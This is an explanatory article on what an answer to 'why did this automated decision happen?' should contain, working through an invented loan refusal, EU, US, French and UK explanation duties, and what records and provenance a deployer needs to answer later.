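# Explaining Past Automated Decisions in Human-Supervised Machine Learning: What an Answer to "Why Did This Happen?" Should Contain

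## What is someone asking when they ask why a past automated decision happened?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models when they decide about loans, scans, job interviews and benefits. These programs learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Often the model makes a recommendation, and a person, the overseer, can approve, change or stop it. The model and overseer together make up a human-supervised system. The organisation that uses the system, the deployer, may later receive an explanation query, which is a request to know why a particular outcome occurred. People who ask "why" can want different things, so a true answer may still not address the question they meant.

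*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a human-understandable description of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which almost any clarifying information counts as an explanation. A clear leaflet on how a bank scores its customers, for example, does not meet the definition because it does not describe a particular decision.

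### One refusal, four things to explain

In an invented example, someone applies to a bank for a loan, and a model gives the application a score of 0.48. The bank has set its threshold at 0.60, so the model's recommendation is to refuse. A loan officer opens the file, confirms the refusal after 40 seconds and types the note "insufficient savings". The applicant asks why.

| What happened | In the loan case | The question it invites |
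|---|---|---|
| Model output | A score of 0.48 | Why 0.48 and not something higher? |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Why does 0.48 lead to advice to refuse? |
| Decision | The officer confirms, and the bank refuses | Why did the bank refuse, when the officer could have approved? |
| Later outcome | Perhaps the applicant loses a purchase that depended on the loan | Why did the purchase fall through? |

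The score depends on the model and the application data. The recommendation also depends on the threshold, which people at the bank chose; with a threshold below 0.48, the same score would have led to a recommendation to approve. The decision also depends on the officer, who could have overridden the recommendation without changing the score. So an account of the model alone explains only the first row and part of the second. The later outcome also depends on factors outside the bank, such as other lenders and a seller's deadline. Nobody can observe whether this applicant would have repaid the loan, because the bank never made it.

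The question in the first row can be divided further. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent job candidate whom an algorithm rejects, and lists five questions she might be asking when she asks why: which of her features caused the rejection, which merely correlated with it, what statistical assumptions and optimisation goals shaped the model in training, what part the training data played, and which facts about her the model took in. Most methods for explaining such models deal with only the first two. But the rejection may also depend on what the company chose as the model's target. If staff turnover is expensive, for example, the company may have defined a good employee as one who stays a long time. A bank's model also has a target, which a list of the applicant's features will not reveal.

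### What the overseer could have done

The question also changes with the form of supervision. The loan officer approves each case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by its causal structure and calls this position a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person's contribution. A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, so the 40 seconds don't change the classification.

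With a power to override, the system goes ahead by default, and the person can stop or alter the result but is not necessary for it. On the screen, this can look nearly the same as an arrangement that requires the person's approval. On a well-known scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion at one level if the human approves, and at the next level unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between those two levels. Suppose the bank sent out refusals automatically unless an officer objected within the hour. The applicant would get the same letter, but its history would contain a human omission instead of a human act, and the question for the officer would be "why did you not step in?"

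In the remaining common form of supervision, someone monitors a system that acts by itself, by watching a dashboard or reviewing last week's decisions. A reviewer who comes in after a decision has taken effect can change future decisions but not that one. It is pointless to ask them why they confirmed a refusal they may never have seen. The applicant can instead ask why the bank let the system refuse loans on its own, and why reviewers had not caught the problem.

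The terms for human oversight are not settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who monitor and step in on exceptions, and people over the loop, who set objectives and review overall performance. It identifies a weakness in each position: approval becomes rubber-stamping when there are many cases, monitoring depends on vigilance that declines over time, and aggregate review detects harm to an individual late. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue for several layers at once: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who track the system over many cases and redesign or retrain it, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. A bank with all of these has several human contributions to account for besides the officer's, which is the most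 visible.

### Presuppositions, and what, how and why

Much of the thinking about why-questions comes from philosophy and psychology. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question, and a why-question as "why" followed by a yes-or-no question. The presupposition is what the asker assumes to be true in that yes-or-no question. "Why did the computer refuse me?" presupposes that the computer refused. In the loan case, the computer recommended refusal and a person confirmed it, so an honest answer has to correct that presupposition before giving any causes.

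Miller separates three kinds of question by the reasoning they need. What-questions, such as "What did the officer open before confirming?", ask for facts, including facts that have to be inferred from those on record. How-questions ask which causes, if removed, would have prevented the event, and he counts "what if" questions among them. Why-questions are the hardest because they require someone to imagine other events in place of what happened. The difference between how- and why-questions is small, but the order is useful because someone needs to establish what savings figure the model and the officer had before working out whether larger savings would have changed the refusal.

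Someone who asks "why" may want to know the process that led to something ("how come?") or its purpose ("what for?"). Miller attributes this distinction to the philosopher Dennett. The score of 0.48 can be explained by the process that produced it, and the threshold of 0.60 can also be explained by the bank's purpose in choosing it.

### Rather than what?

Miller's most strongly emphasized finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the first. The event that happened is the fact, and the alternative the asker has in mind is the foil. In his example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

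The applicant's short question could have any of these foils:

- Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?
- Why did it refuse me, when it approved my colleague, who earns the same?
- Why did it refuse me this year, when it approved me last year?

The three questions correspond to contrasts that Miller takes from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber: between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between two times. They also call for different evidence. The first calls for this file, the second for another person's file, and the third for last year's file and the model and threshold the bank used then. "Insufficient savings" may answer the first question, but it doesn't answer the second if the colleague's savings are just as small. Miller quotes the philosopher Lipton's rule that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart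 in the history of not-Q.

A known foil makes the explainer's work easier, because they need to explain only the difference between two cases. If the foil is unknown, the obvious default is "rather than not refusing", and Lipton showed that a full answer to that question requires all the causes. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions have no foil. These questions, typically asked out of curiosity, are about a plain fact and require an unbroken causal chain.

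When a why-question leaves its foil unstated, the listener has to guess it. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) begins with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, replied "because that's where the money is". He had answered "why banks rather than other places?" The paper's experiment gave about 200 people 15 short scenes. One group picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what would happen next, which alternative was closest to the event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened tracked the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what would happen next. Listeners seem to work backwards from the outcome to what might have surprised the asker.

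That is somewhat encouraging for a bank clerk answering a letter, but the participants were told to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew, and a loan applicant doesn't know about the threshold or the officer's note. Using a chatbot to make the guess adds another risk. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2's in 10, while those of two small models matched in only 6 and 5. These are not the newest models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

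*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) is about software agents that act on programmed beliefs, desires and intentions. Its method avoids guessing the foil by covering every valid one, so a factor goes into the answer if it belongs in the explanation for any of them. The valid foils are, roughly, the other actions open to the agent at the same choice point. For the loan officer, those might be approving the loan or referring the file upwards. Covering them all would make the answer longer, and it could still miss what the applicant wanted to know, because the colleague's loan is not one of them. Miller warns that getting a foil from people can be difficult, but for a bank answering a letter, asking the applicant still seems the better first step.

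A wrong guess about what someone is asking may also go unnoticed. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model's decision on a credit-limit increase. When participants wanted something that an explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer from what it did contain. Some took curves showing how the score changes with one feature as evidence of how much that feature mattered. Further explanations did not reliably correct such errors. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the error is, but an applicant who gets a good answer to a question they didn't ask may well be satisfied with it and still misunderstand the decision.

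### Three questions an explanation should answer

Doshi-Velez and colleagues approach the matter from law and ask what an explanation must let an observer find out. Their principle is that the observer should be able to tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output. They turn this into three questions, of which an explanation should answer at least one:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
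2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The first helps show whether someone used a forbidden factor or ignored a required one. The second shows whether a factor changed the result, which matters when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. The third is about consistency. They note that a bank may properly let income decide a loan application, but may not give it more weight in one case than in another that looks the same.

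A list of main factors would satisfy the "at least one" requirement without answering the applicant with the colleague. The questions are also framed for a single decision-maker with one set of inputs, but the loan involved both a model and an officer. The model had the application data, while the officer had the file and the model's recommendation. The second question therefore has to cover both whether larger savings would have raised the score to 0.60 and whether they would have led the officer to act differently. Someone can answer the first part by changing the savings figure and rerunning the model, but the result won't show what the officer would have done.

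### Causes, reasons and blame

The note "insufficient savings" is hard to classify, partly because people use several neighbouring words as if they meant the same.

The note could be a cause, a reason or a justification. On the counterfactual view that Miller describes, a *cause* is something without which the event would not have happened. Low savings caused the refusal if the bank would have approved the same applicant with more savings. This test is unreliable when the model and the officer would each have refused anyway. A *reason* is a belief or desire that a person acted on, so the savings were the officer's reason only if the officer had them in mind when confirming the refusal. A *justification* shows why a decision is a good one and need not describe how anyone reached it. The bank's lending rules might support the refusal even if neither the model nor the officer gave savings any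 weight.

*Causal responsibility* is the degree to which the score and the officer's confirmation each contributed to the refusal. *Blame* adds a judgement on conduct. The officer deserves it only if spending 40 seconds on the file was less care than the officer owed and was able to give. *Liability* is a legal consequence and can arise without blame. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to strict liability in American product law, under which a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages whatever led the maker to that design. If a similar rule covered lending, the bank would owe compensation for a wrongful refusal however carefully the officer had read the file.

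A deployer has a motive to offer a justification when the asker wanted a cause. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to build trust. But this is bad for an applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal, because a convincing wrong explanation leads them to dispute something that didn't cause it.

### Who is asking

The applicant first needs information to check and act on. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), one purpose of refusal notices in American credit law is to show consumers where their application fell short, so that they can improve it or correct errors. If the bank has the wrong savings figure, the most valuable part of the answer is that figure. Some applicants will want more. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected the questions that lay people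 asked about two systems, one for employment prediction and one for health monitoring. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system's deployment, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The interviewees were deciding whether to adopt a system, not disputing a decision, but someone who has just been refused a loan could easily have the same questions about intentions.

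The officer may ask too, perhaps after a complaint. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that a case needs action and have enough control to act. The officer therefore needs to know whether the recommendation was wrong, whether anything on the screen showed this, and whether they could in practice have overridden it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends showing the overseer the model's confidence, the drivers of its output and its limits at the moment of decision. If the bank works out those drivers only after the complaint, they may explain the score, but they cannot have been the officer's reason for confirming it.

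An investigator, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court, usually already suspects that something went wrong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when it would be useful to know that the decision was wrong, and when doubtful inputs, a result that makes no sense, or distrust of whoever decided give reason to suspect an error. The investigator needs a way to compare cases, because some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, and also needs the order of events, because aggregate figures cannot assign blame for one decision. For the loan, the investigator needs the applicant's own file, with the score, the threshold, the 40 seconds and the note, along with many other files that the same officer handled.

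## What do laws and official guidance require the answer to say?

Some applicants have a legal right to an answer. What it must contain depends on where they live, whether a business or a public body made the decision, and how much the machine contributed. European data protection law is mainly about how a person's data led to a result. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado statute focus on the system's role in the decision. French law requires more detail than any of these, but only from public bodies. The legal text for each duty is often only a sentence or two, so a lot depends on how courts and scholars interpret it.

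### The GDPR: the procedure actually applied

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, lets people ask an organisation what it holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the organisation to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. This applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

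The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Some national courts read the regulation narrowly. An appeal court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the weights that a model gives its factors across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Under either approach, applicants would not learn which factor mattered most in their own case.

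The main authority is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the company had reached that result. It replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and relied on trade secrecy to withhold the rest. Yet the information it sent her showed very good credit standing.

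An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told CK enough. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

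The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the company must provide it even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula alone, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Giving CK the formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been sufficient.

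People subject to a solely automated decision have a right to give their point of view and contest the decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union observed that they can't fully use that right without understanding the reasons. So an accurate description is not enough if it gives the reader nothing to argue with. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, goes slightly further than the matching sentence of the judgment by stating that people must understand how the company used their data as well as which data it used. The release is not binding, but it is hard to see how anyone could describe a procedure without explaining how it uses the data.

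The judgment also allows for counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the model's output. For profiling like CK's, a national court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but the Court does not require this. In the invented loan case, the bank could tell the applicant what savings would have raised the score from 0.48 to the threshold of 0.60. That figure alone would not reveal what other data the model used, so a careful bank would also list the data.

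The words "actually applied" matter most when the company's account does not match its real calculation, as seemed to happen in CK's case. If she had only been missing the profile that the phone operator relied on, she could obtain it through her right of access. But if the real profiling and the "equal weighting" produced different results, the company must explain the difference. By the same standard, a bank could not tell an applicant that savings lowered the score if something else did.

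The Court gave CK less help with checking the answer. Her right to verify her own data comes from another part of Article 15(1), and the Court did not adopt the expert's demand for comparison scores. If an answer would include other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national legislature can't make that decision in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access wherever it would endanger a business secret.

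The loan applicant may struggle to find the right organisation to ask. The phone operator refused CK, but her claim was against the company that scored her. If a bank buys its scores from another company, an applicant may have to write to both. The bank could also argue that its officer made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated. The Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment limits that argument where a lender draws strongly on an outside score, but doesn't remove it in every case.

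### The AI Act: the system's role and the main elements of the decision

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with decisions in which a person takes part. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's copy of the current text, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An officer's confirmation does not exclude a refusal, because the bank still based its decision on the score.

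Under this right, the deployer must explain, clearly and meaningfully, what role the AI system had in the procedure that led to the decision and what the decision's main elements were. For the loan, explaining the system's role would mean saying that the model scored the application, that a score below 0.60 led to advice to refuse, and that an officer then had to confirm. The article does not define the main elements of the decision, but since they concern the bank's decision as a whole, they would presumably include the grounds for refusal and perhaps what the officer considered. The article also does not mention the input data, the weights of factors or what would have changed the result.

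The note "insufficient savings" would fail the first part because it leaves out the model. A detailed account of the score alone might fail the second. The bank must provide both parts even if another company built the model.

Article 86 does not cover the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. It is also subject to exceptions and restrictions in EU law, and in national law that complies with EU law. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

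This last exception matters for loans. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. According to Górski, the explanation must cover the processing's logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision. This right requires only that automated processing be involved, so it is more likely than the GDPR right to still apply when an officer confirms the result. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. That may be a little too strong, since Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that the other right covers the same content, and the directive does not expressly mention the system's role in the procedure. But explaining the processing's effects on the decision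 comes close to describing that role, so Article 86 may add little.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), gives the new dates. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Those sections cover how systems are classified as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of the organisations that provide and use them.

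Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the default date, with exceptions that do not include Chapter IX. Judging by the wording of the dates alone, the right already applies.

A bank could still object that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that no Annex III system has that legal status until the rules that classify it as high-risk apply in December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 along with Chapter III but did not. The applicant's reading fits the text of Article 113 better, but the bank's is not frivolous, because it fits the Act's structure.

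*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a transitional rule for high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's application date. The Act applies to operators of these systems only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. The rule refers to the whole regulation, so it may limit Article 86 as well. If it does, a bank whose model was in service before that date might owe no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly changes the model's design.

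FPF does not discuss Article 86 in its overview, and the Commission's copy of the article gives no separate date for it. Based on the dates, the right appears to apply now, but a deployer can argue that it doesn't, and no authority appears to have settled the question. An applicant who asks today would do well to cite the GDPR too.

### Colorado and California: what role the technology played

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed by the governor on 14 May 2026, covers consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, housing, jobs, insurance and public benefits. The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Examples include scoring and recommending. The loan model would probably meet this test even though an officer confirmed its recommendation,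 but a bank could try to show that the output did not affect the outcome because the officer would have refused the loan anyway.

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days from the decision to give the consumer three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the role that the technology played in it
- a simple process for requesting more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
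- an explanation of the consumer's rights to correct data and seek human review

Unlike the GDPR and Article 86, the law requires this first answer even if the consumer doesn't ask for it. The deployer has to provide the further information only on request, and only as much of it as the developer has supplied.

The required content does not expressly include the factors that produced the output or the reasons for the decision. The 2024 Colorado text that this act replaces would have required the principal reasons, including how, and how much, the system contributed. The new act does require that a person who reviews a decision have access to the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer may therefore know why a score was low, but the act does not expressly require anyone to tell the consumer.

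For a refused borrower, federal law fills part of that gap by requiring lenders to state specific reasons for a refusal. Colorado's act lets a lender rely on its federal notice instead of sending a second one, provided that the federal notice also meets the state requirements. The lender can add a brief statement that covered technology materially influenced the decision, with instructions for obtaining more information. The borrower then has the reasons and the system's role in the same letter, but the act doesn't require the lender to explain how the two are related. For example, the score might have led to the refusal while the stated reason came from the officer's note.

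Consumers can ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected, but not scores, predictions or opinions. They can also request a meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it is doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the act creates no new right for consumers to sue. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027. These rules may include standards for describing the technology's role. Whether a sentence such as "we used an automated score as part of our assessment" is enough will depend largely on them.

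Regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 give people a right of access. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. On request, a business must explain in plain language its specific purpose for using the technology, the technology's logic, and the outcome for the consumer, including how the business used the output. The explanation of the logic must let the consumer understand how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them, which is closer to the EU's duty than to Colorado's.

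But the Californian rules cover only technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The applicant's right of access could therefore depend on the loan officer's role, as it could under the GDPR. California's privacy statute also excludes personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, so many bank loans may be exempt.

### France and the United Kingdom

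France comes closest to requiring an account of how much the machine contributed. Its code on relations between the public and the administration requires public bodies to tell people when an individual decision is based on algorithmic processing. If the person asks, the body must then provide the following in an intelligible form: the degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision, the data it processed and their sources, the parameters and any weighting as applied to that person's situation, and the operations it carried out. A 2017 decree set out this list, provided that disclosure does not reveal secrets protected by law.

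"Degree" and "manner" are separate requirements. A public lender could describe the manner by saying that the model made a recommendation which an officer had to confirm. To describe the degree, it would also have to say how far the recommendation determined the result, which requires knowing whether the officer would have refused the loan without it. The French text gives no method for finding this out. The duty applies only to administrations, so the private bank in the loan example does not owe this answer.

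In the United Kingdom, the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in 2020. This guidance describes six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in accessible and non-technical language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed, manages and operates the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
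- **Data:** what data went into the decision and how the organisation used them.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- **Impact:** how it considered and monitored the effects on the person and on society.

The guidance covers the people involved in a decision more fully than the statutes do, because a responsibility explanation would have to mention the officer and the team that manages the model. However, the guidance is not a statutory code, and the regulator put it under review in 2025 after the Data (Use and Access) Act changed the UK's rules on solely automated decisions. The six types are still a useful checklist, but a bank cannot rely on them to establish what current UK law requires.

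The table compares what each regime requires. "Not named" means that the provision does not expressly mention the item, though a court or regulator might still interpret the provision to require it.

| | GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) | AI Act Art. 86 | Colorado | California | France (public bodies) | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System's role** | As part of the procedure applied | Yes | Yes | How the business used the output | Degree and manner of contribution | Part of rationale |
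| **Human's role** | Not named | Not named, perhaps a main element | Not named | Rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Not named | Part of responsibility |
| **Data** | Which personal data the organisation used | Not named | Types, categories and sources, on request | How the technology processed the person's information | Data and sources | Yes |
| **Logic** | Procedure and principles actually applied | Main elements of the decision | Not named | Yes | Parameters, weighting and operations | Part of rationale |
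| **What would have changed the result** | One acceptable way to explain | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | No separate type |
| **Deadline** | One month from the request, with a possible two-month extension | None in the article | 30 days from the decision | 45 days from the request, with a possible 45-day extension | None in the article on content | None |
| **Route to contest** | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a challenge to the decision | None in the article | Data correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | Opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a person | Complaint to the documents-access commission if the body withholds information | Contact for human review |

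### Justification or technical explanation

Even where a law asks for "logic" or "main elements", a deployer has to choose what kind of statement to write. In his August 2026 paper, Górski argues that technical explanations don't suit consumers, because developers created these methods to inspect and improve their own models, while a refused borrower needs knowledge they can act on. If a bank hands over weights or merely says that it used AI, he calls this a "regulatory fiction", since the bank formally complies without helping anyone.

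He supports this partly with his own earlier studies. Lawyers who saw texts in which software had marked the passages most relevant to its classification were unsure what to make of them. Tax lawyers found the output of technical methods completely unlike the material they normally used. These results show that experts from another field may struggle with such output, but not that a borrower would struggle with a plain sentence about how much more savings they needed. Górski's own survey of methods includes explanations of that sort, including one that lists steps a person could take to reverse a result, such as cancelling credit cards.

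Another of his examples has similar limits. A model may give income 50% of the weight across all cases, while credit history decides a particular case. This is a good reason not to send the applicant a list of average weights, which the Amsterdam court's approach would allow. But it does not show that the applicant needs a legal justification, because a technical explanation of the individual case could solve the problem.

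Górski's stronger point comes from a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, in which they defend it. A judge gives reasons based on facts and law, and nobody expects a description of the judge's thought process or which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply report that the expert decided, and in Górski's view a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply cite the score.

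He wants the bank to give a convincing account of the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. In its letter about the invented refusal, the bank would state the applicant's savings, cite the lending rule they failed to meet, and explain why the law allows it to use that information. The Consumer Credit Directive requires a creditworthiness assessment to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, so the applicant could dispute each step. A technical explanation might show that a postcode lowered the score, but not whether the bank was allowed to use postcodes. Official guidance already asks for some justification. According to Górski, the European Data Protection Board endorses guidelines that ask an organisation to say which categories of data it used and why it considers them pertinent.

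The main reply is that a justification may hide the actual cause. Górski's distinction depends on the gap between the reasons people give and what moved them, which can include bias and intuition. He treats this gap as normal in human decisions and as a reason not to demand a report of the inner process, but it gives an applicant who suspects discrimination a reason to demand one. Górski's own example is a technical explanation that reveals that a model discriminates by age, which the person could then use in court. A letter based on the bank's lending rules would probably not mention age at all. It could correctly cite low savings without revealing that a younger person with the same savings would have got the loan.

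Górski's proposal to have large language models draft justifications makes this worry more pressing. He suggests giving the models the case data and the output of technical methods. He admits that they can produce false statements and "seemingly convincing" arguments, and he would add a layer of logical rules to support them. The rules could keep the letter consistent with the bank's lending policy, but the letter could still give the wrong cause unless someone also checks it against the calculation that produced the score.

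The comparison with judges is also less reassuring than it looks, because a higher court can read the evidence and check whether it supports the judgment, whereas a refused borrower usually can't see the model, the threshold or the officer's screen. The borrower therefore has little evidence to dispute a well-written letter.

EU law currently supports part of Górski's position. The Court of Justice of the European Union agrees that a formula is not enough and that people need reasons they can contest. But it also requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a justification that someone writes afterwards from the lending rules does not meet that requirement. It is safer to establish the causes of the refusal first and then argue that they were lawful grounds for it.

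## What must be recorded at the time so that the question can be answered later?

A bank can explain the procedure it actually applied only if it kept evidence of that procedure. Suppose the applicant in the invented loan case asks for an explanation four months after the refusal. By then the bank may have retrained its model, the credit agency may have updated its file on the applicant, and the officer may have handled hundreds of other cases. An organization can choose what to record by drafting the sentences an answer might contain and checking what evidence each one needs.

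| What the bank records | In the loan case | What it can't claim without this |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | The savings figure the model received, with its source and date | "The model had the right savings figure." |
| Model version and threshold | The version in use that day, and 0.60 | "A score of 0.60 would have led to advice to approve." |
| Score | 0.48 | "Your score was 0.12 below the threshold." |
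| Recommendation | Refuse | "The officer followed the model's advice." |
| Officer's screen | What it displayed, and which documents the officer opened | "The officer had your savings on screen before confirming." |
| Time spent | 40 seconds | "The officer had your file open for 40 seconds." |
| Action | Confirmed, by an officer who could have approved | "Someone with the power to approve the loan confirmed the refusal." |
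| Stated reason | "Insufficient savings", and when the officer typed it | "The officer gave this reason before you complained." |
| Later changes | Corrected data, edited notes, new scores | "This is the file as it was on the day." |

The bank can fill some gaps in the record later. If the recommendation is missing, the bank can work out what it should have been from the score and threshold. It may also be able to recompute a missing score from the stored inputs and the same model. But rerunning the model won't reveal what was on the officer's screen or how long the file was open, so the bank has to record both at the time.

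Overwriting data can be worse than losing it. Say the bank had the wrong savings figure and the applicant later corrected it. If the new figure replaces the old one, anyone who opens the file will see healthy savings next to a score of 0.48 and look for the cause somewhere else.

Even a complete record supports only modest claims about the officer. The file was open for 40 seconds, but the officer may have spent half that time on the phone. The note records what the officer typed, but people don't always report their own reasons accurately.

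### Provenance: how the pieces connect

An answer also has to connect these items, for example by showing that this score came from that savings figure. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for doing so. It describes the history of a thing, its provenance, with three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a score or a decision.
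- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as scoring an application.
- An **agent** bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Named links connect the entities, activities and agents in the record. In the loan case, the scoring run is an activity that *used* the application data and *generated* the score, with the bank's software as the associated agent. The officer's review is another activity, which used both the file and the recommendation and generated the refusal. The officer *acted on behalf of* the bank. The bank's lending rules can appear as a *plan*, the standard's term for steps that an agent intends to follow. An investigator can trace these links from the refusal back to the savings figure and whoever supplied it.

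The phrase "fixed aspects" helps with the overwriting problem. In the standard's example, when someone drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can count as two entities. The original savings figure and the corrected one would also be separate entities, with a link marking the corrected one as a revision of the original.

PROV-DM distinguishes using something from being influenced by it. If a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. The standard doesn't specify how to establish derivation, so somebody has to decide that an input mattered, or program the software to assume so. A link between the officer's review and the savings figure may therefore show only that the figure was available during the review.

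### Writing explanations from the record

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, tested whether software could use such a graph to explain loan decisions. In a three-month project with the UK data protection regulator, they built a simulated lender. Its model estimates the probability that a borrower won't repay. The system rejects applications above 50% and approves those at 20% or below, and a simulated loan officer decides the rest.

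In workshops with the regulator's experts, the team identified 13 categories of explanation. Some answer an applicant's questions, such as where the data came from or whether the decision was solely automated. Others cover what the institution did, such as who selected the data and when someone last checked the model's accuracy. For each category, a query extracts the relevant part of the graph and the software fills in a sentence template.

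The demonstrator supported eight categories. The team left out the three on fairness and bias because there was no agreed definition. Two more needed records of human processes outside the pipeline, including how the lender chose its threshold. A bank that logs a threshold of 0.60 has the same gap unless it also keeps the minutes or memo recording that choice.

In one worked example, the model estimates the risk of non-payment at about 35% and recommends approval, but the officer rejects the application. The graph identifies the officer by a staff number and lists the information used in the review: the application, the credit history, the credit score and the recommendation. It doesn't include a reason for the rejection. A lender with only this record could prove that the officer overrode the model but couldn't tell the applicant why the officer rejected the application.

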